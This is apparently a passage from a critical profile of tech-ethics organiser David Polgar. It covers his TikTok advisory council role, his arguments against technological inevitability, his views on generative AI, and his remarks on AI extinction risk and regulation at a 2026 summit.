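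Advice might have mattered most on the working conditions of moderators, who spend their days looking at material that other people should not have to see. An account of the European industry from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes burnout, psychotic episodes, surveillance at work, and targets that leave no time for adequate breaks. It ranks Teleperformance among the three biggest moderation contractors in Europe, but the focus groups it mentions were with moderators at Accenture and Telus, so it is evidence about the industry rather than about Teleperformance. A council with moderators' wellbeing on its agenda could have published something on breaks or targets, which would have tested its independence better than another report on child safety.

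The circle of people involved was small. Farah Lalani, Teleperformance's vice president for trust and safety policy, was one of two contacts for the council. She had earlier started the World Economic Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety, which Polgar served as an expert adviser, and she is a mentor through All Tech Is Human, according to RegHorizon's *Farah Lalani*. Nothing shows how Polgar got his seat. His network exists to create such connections, which make cooperation easier but may also make it awkward for an adviser to embarrass the company.

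Polgar also appears in *TikTok, Boom.*, a 90-minute documentary directed by Shalini Kantayya that played at the Sundance festival in 2022. The film follows several young users and approaches the app with "a healthy skepticism" about security and racial bias, according to Sundance Institute's *TikTok, Boom*. It was nominated for a 2023 News and Documentary Emmy for business and economic documentary, according to ITVS's *TikTok, Boom*. Polgar's appearance suggests that his council seat did not stop him from taking part in critical work about the company, though it does not show that he criticised TikTok himself.

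His earlier advisory work was mostly for organizations that do not run platforms. Besides the World Economic Forum coalition, he sat on the advisory board of the Technology and Adolescent Mental Wellness program, according to a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. That role fit with his years of speaking to schools and parents.

### Access and borrowed reputation

One argument for taking a seat like the one at TikTok is that an adviser may hear about a product before its release. Journalists and legislators usually learn of it afterward, when changing it is expensive. Speaking generally rather than about his own seat, Polgar told TheBridge that society could reduce "unintended consequences" by considering them early, and that policymakers too often had to "clean up the mess of ill-considered roll-outs". A specialist in faked video such as Farid could have warned TikTok that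 a planned detection method would fail before the company came to rely on it. But this works only if the company shows its advisers plans that are still open to change. Advisers who see only finished policies have better access than the press but not much more influence.

Nunziato said in 2020 that inviting in outside experts "shows organizational maturity and humility". TikTok quoted her in its announcement, before the council had held a meeting. The company therefore benefited from the members' reputations before hearing any of their advice, while the members had no guarantee of getting anything in return.

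Experience elsewhere supports this doubt. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) describes years of surveys, roundtables and advisory councils that brought platforms visibility but "too often" failed to affect decisions. PwC sells consulting services, and "too often" is vague, but its recommendation that companies should track what changed because of outside input and tell people is sensible.

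Polgar thinks platforms lack the incentives to change, which is another reason for doubt, because advice cannot make a harmful feature less profitable. He also told Epstein that he feared companies would co-opt All Tech Is Human.

An adviser without a vote has one form of leverage, which is to threaten to resign and say why. Because this leverage comes from the reputation that members lend the company, it is strongest when the company badly needs their support, as TikTok did in the spring of 2020. A member who would never leave gives up that leverage. It is unknown whether anyone on TikTok's council ever made such a threat.

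Confidential meetings can be defended too, since companies will not show unreleased plans to people who may publish them. But TikTok could have protected its plans and still released a list of the council's recommendations and the company's replies after a year's delay. Polgar had complained in 2020 that platforms told the public too little about how they moderated. Such a list would have addressed part of his complaint at the one platform where he had a council seat. It is not known whether he asked for one.

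## His present role and his views on AI

Polgar's public work as founder and president of All Tech Is Human now consists mostly of bringing people together and speaking to them. The organisation has a separate executive director, and how the two divide the work is not public. In 2025 he opened and closed its annual Responsible Tech Summit, and he addressed a gathering on AI and the creative industries held with the Canadian consulate in New York, according to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit Recap*. The latest event listed in the organisation's *In-Person Gatherings* was a holiday gathering in Washington on 2 December 2026 with the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. He also speaks at outside events. SXSW London lists him as a speaker and credits him with talks at Harvard, Yale, Columbia and Princeton, but gives no dates or titles.

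All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Guide 2026* (2026) came out on 15 October under the theme "resisting inevitability and taking back control". On 29 October the organisation held its summit at the Times Center in Manhattan, planning for 375 leaders and streaming the sessions free. It aimed to turn the field's ethical frameworks and voluntary commitments into working systems of governance and oversight, according to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit 2026. From Principles to Power* (2026). Panels covered testing AI models, children's safety, fraud, and responsibility for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf.

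Polgar's job includes fundraising, though there is little public evidence of what he does beyond thanking funders from the stage. Ten of the 2026 summit's twelve named supporters, including Microsoft, Google and Mastercard, had a speaker or moderator on stage, judging by All Tech Is Human's report of the day (2026). Mastercard also co-wrote All Tech Is Human's *Building Inter-party Trust in AI* (2026), a white paper on managing AI risk between companies.

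There is no evidence that money bought anyone a speaking place, and several sharp critics of the industry also spoke. But the panellists who discussed responsibility for AI agents came from Microsoft, Mastercard and Duco, which tests AI systems for companies and labs. They cautioned against rushing into new laws for agents. The moderator belonged to a group that campaigns for enforceable safeguards, but the debate would have been better with a panellist who wanted new laws.

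### The case against inevitability

The theme of the 2026 guide restates the idea behind the organisation's name. Polgar told NYU's Alliance for Public Interest Technology that the opposite view is to see technology as "this runaway train that is just happening to us". On Pondering AI, in about 2021, he objected to talk of a coming singularity, when machines are supposed to escape human control. He said that people who believe the date is already fixed lose their sense of agency.

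He therefore argues for public participation. The public decides which inventions succeed, whatever their makers predict. But rules lag behind products, so he thinks the people affected by a technology should have a say while it is still being developed. He compares this to planning a bridge or a high-speed railway, where a sensible government would consult an urban planner, a sociologist and the people who live nearby as well as engineers.

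He cites the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that companies spent billions of dollars promoting as everyone's future, as evidence of the public's power. By 2025, he told the NYU alliance, "hardly anybody" was using it and it had been "an utter complete flop". Buyers had also rejected Apple's expensive headsets. This is a good counterexample to the claim that whatever the technology industry backs will succeed, but it is much weaker evidence that the public can steer a technology many people find useful.

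Unlike the metaverse, AI has clearly caught on. In its sponsor's entry for the 2026 summit, published by All Tech Is Human, Microsoft's software development site GitHub says that more than 140,000 organisations have adopted its AI coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub sells Copilot, so the figure is not independent, and some of those organisations may hardly use the product.

Wide use of AI does not make Polgar wrong about inevitability. Cars spread everywhere, and societies still chose to require seat belts, an example he once gave Capterra. But wide use shifts the argument from whether people will use AI to how they will use it, and the metaverse is not a helpful example there. People rejected it by not buying it, without the public having any role in designing a better one. If refusing to buy were enough, there would be little need for the participation that Polgar recommends.

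He had made this point himself on Pondering AI, where he rejected the idea that technologists can be left to build things while the public decides to "either buy it or not buy it", because technology changes society for everyone. This argument supports his conclusion better than the metaverse does, and he would do well to return to it.

### When someone else makes the choice

The Copilot figure counts organisations, and managers usually decide what an organisation adopts. A programmer who dislikes the assistant may have to use it anyway. Job applicants have even less say. In the notes to an episode of his podcast *Ethical Machines* about AI interviewers, Blackman points out that an applicant may have to convince an AI system that she is right for the job. She can refuse only by giving up her chance at the job. The same problem arises in schools. Joshua Elder of the Siegel Family Endowment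 told the 2026 summit that someone had once pitched him an AI tool to catch students cheating. Schools would buy such a tool and use it on their students.

People who dislike AI therefore cannot always avoid it. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Year With AI* (2026), the journalists Nilay Patel and Joanna Stern discussed in May 2026 students who had booed advocates of AI at graduation ceremonies, part of a growing backlash among the young. Those students may well go on to work for employers that use AI.

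Polgar's best answer is collective action. In August 2025 he and Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI ethics, recorded a conversation before an audience of about 200. According to Blackman's notes, which do not separate his views from Polgar's, they discussed how AI makes people sadder, how little the companies care, and how people can organise to push them. A worker who cannot refuse a tool alone may be able to bargain over it through a union. At the 2026 summit, Beth Goldberg, who runs the philanthropic fund Humanity AI, cited musicians and Hollywood unions that had bargained collectively with AI companies. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) classifies many more such efforts, by individuals as well as groups.

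It is less clear how a seat at the table would work. In a short piece, *How to Tackle Thorny Tech & Society Issues*, Polgar asks why so many people agree that technology causes serious problems and yet feel stuck. The piece introduces a guide, and All Tech Is Human's *Our tech future is not inevitable* (2025) sets out its suggested approach, which is to build a team from all the groups concerned, find relevant frameworks, diagnose the issue, think of solutions, test them repeatedly and then establish governance. This is reasonable advice for almost any project, but it leaves governance until last and has no step for settling a disagreement like the one over Apple's plan to tackle child abuse images.

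A summit for 375 leaders also includes a narrow group. Goldberg described a project closer to Polgar's idea of a bridge. Her team at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, spent long periods listening to residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, before building an online town hall with them, and a tenth of the town took part.

Polgar can put legislators and critics on the same stage, as he did at the summit, but neither he nor the critics will necessarily be there when lobbyists press for changes to a bill. Alex Bores, the assembly member who championed New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, told the summit that industry lobbying had forced him to give up a requirement for audits. He could have kept a weaker version, but he feared it would become a ceiling, so he dropped the requirement entirely and passed the rules on safety and disclosure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company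 Humane Intelligence, said that foundations' rules against lobbying keep civil society out of such negotiations.

### Generative AI

Polgar's fullest remarks on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, come from an episode of the podcast *Humans of AI*. Writer, a company that sells generative AI to businesses, produces the podcast. Weaver (2024) wrote up the conversation for the company's blog in *Navigating the ethical implications of generative AI*.

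Polgar worried about "thoughtless communication". He said AI lets people send far more messages, but those who use it to "scale intimacy" end up with a larger number of less valuable relationships. This reminded him of a Ray Bradbury story in which two humanoid doubles end up talking to each other. He had made a similar complaint about texting in 2014.

He was happy for AI to handle requests for information. All Tech Is Human's Slack group then had 8,000 members, many of whom asked the same questions, and he thought AI could answer them quickly and add useful context. He also wanted enough legal protection for artists and writers to earn a living, which he called "a little bit of a Goldilocks zone", but he did not specify how much protection that would take.

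The distinction between information and intimacy is sensible, but many messages involve both. A manager who answers a worried employee's question about redundancy is giving information, but the employee will still care whether the manager wrote the answer. Help from AI is also not always thoughtless. Alison Lee, a researcher on young people and technology, told the 2026 summit about a young man whose AI helped him make up with his girlfriend after a fight and the next day took his side when he ranted. One story proves little, but this one suggests that how a person uses AI matters as well as the kind of message.

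The "marionette" worry sometimes attached to Polgar's name also comes from the podcast, specifically from the title of a rebroadcast, *The "Marionette Threat" of Generative AI* (Thompson, 2025). Neither Thompson's notes nor Weaver's article explains the word or quotes Polgar using it. It could mean that people end up saying words that software has written for them, which would fit his other remarks, but this is a guess. The rebroadcast appeared in November 2025, but the conversation took place no later than February 2024, so the rebroadcast is not evidence of a newer view.

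Polgar has been more practical about AI in business. MIT Sloan Management Review asked whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, and he said they were not. He wrote that people were more aware of the risks but saw generative AI through a "mystical newness lens" and froze, when it mostly posed "classic dilemmas around copyright, data protection, and false advertising". His answer is undated, but it came after the August 2023 profile in MIT Technology Review. Later evidence supports his complaint about risk management. Trevor Hughes, who heads IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, told the 2026 summit that only 17 percent of organisations had mature AI governance.

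Treating AI as an old problem is practical because a company already has lawyers who understand copyright and advertising. It works less well where AI behaves in new ways. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who audits algorithms, told the same summit that a narrow hiring algorithm produces a predictable score, whereas chatbots are so unpredictable that nobody can truly audit the most advanced models. A company's lawyers may not be able to determine reliably whether such a system will make false claims about a product.

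Polgar has also warned against letting AI crowd out other technology issues. He told the NYU alliance that "catch phrases come out" and everyone then reshapes their work around them, as happened with blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. At the 2026 summit he presented his organisation as a lasting community that does not chase a single issue. Yet AI was in the summit's title and most of its sessions. This focus is defensible, since AI now affects older problems such as fraud and child abuse, and a conference on either would have to discuss it. But AI's effect on so many other problems also weakens the comparison with blockchain, which ended up in a niche.

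### Extinction risk, alignment and regulation

Polgar opened the October 2026 summit by saying that AI isn't going to "wipe us out in the next ten years". He wanted people to work on harms that are already here, including intimate images made or shared without consent, algorithmic bias and harm to children. The forecast is his clearest public statement on extinction, but All Tech Is Human reports no argument for it.

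Some specialists think he is badly wrong. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, believes human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Krueger's warning is hard to dismiss as talk of a runaway train, because it depends on what governments do, and Polgar's forecast is more fatalistic than Krueger's. If people's decisions determine where technology goes, they also help determine whether AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years, and Polgar cannot know in advance that they will decide well.

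Polgar can defend his priorities without the forecast, because someone can take extinction seriously and still think scarce money should go first to known harms to children. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) put more urgent harms first partly because researchers had limited resources. It also cited signs that AI progress had slowed, but those are now out of date. Polgar's guests disagreed about the choice. Chowdhury said the focus on existential risk had crowded out attention to present harms such as bias, while Bores refused to choose between the two and wanted audits, liability and steep fines for both.

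Polgar often uses the word "alignment", and he uses it in his own way. On Pondering AI he called aligning AI with human values "one of the most important issues out there", then talked about who takes part in decisions. AI researchers usually mean the technical problem of making a system reliably do what people intend. Melanie Plaza, chief technology officer of the AI company AE Studio, told the 2026 summit that this problem is still unsolved. A company could consult everybody its product affects, write down exactly what they want, and still build a system that does something else. Polgar does not appear to have commented publicly on that difficulty.

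He also does not appear to have said whether he would support a pause in AI development. Plaza and another guest, Hale Sirin of Schmidt Sciences, treated a pause as a chance to speed up safety research rather than as a solution. The organisation's publications are not a reliable guide to his opinions. Rebekah Tweed was the lead author of its 2025 report on responsible AI, and Polgar was one of three people who gave strategic and editorial support, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *2025 Responsible AI Impact Report* (2025).

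He does not appear to have taken a position on the RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act or any other particular AI law. He came closest at the end of his welcome speech in October 2026, when he recommended New York as a middle ground between Silicon Valley's speed and the EU's caution. He did not say which European rules he would keep.
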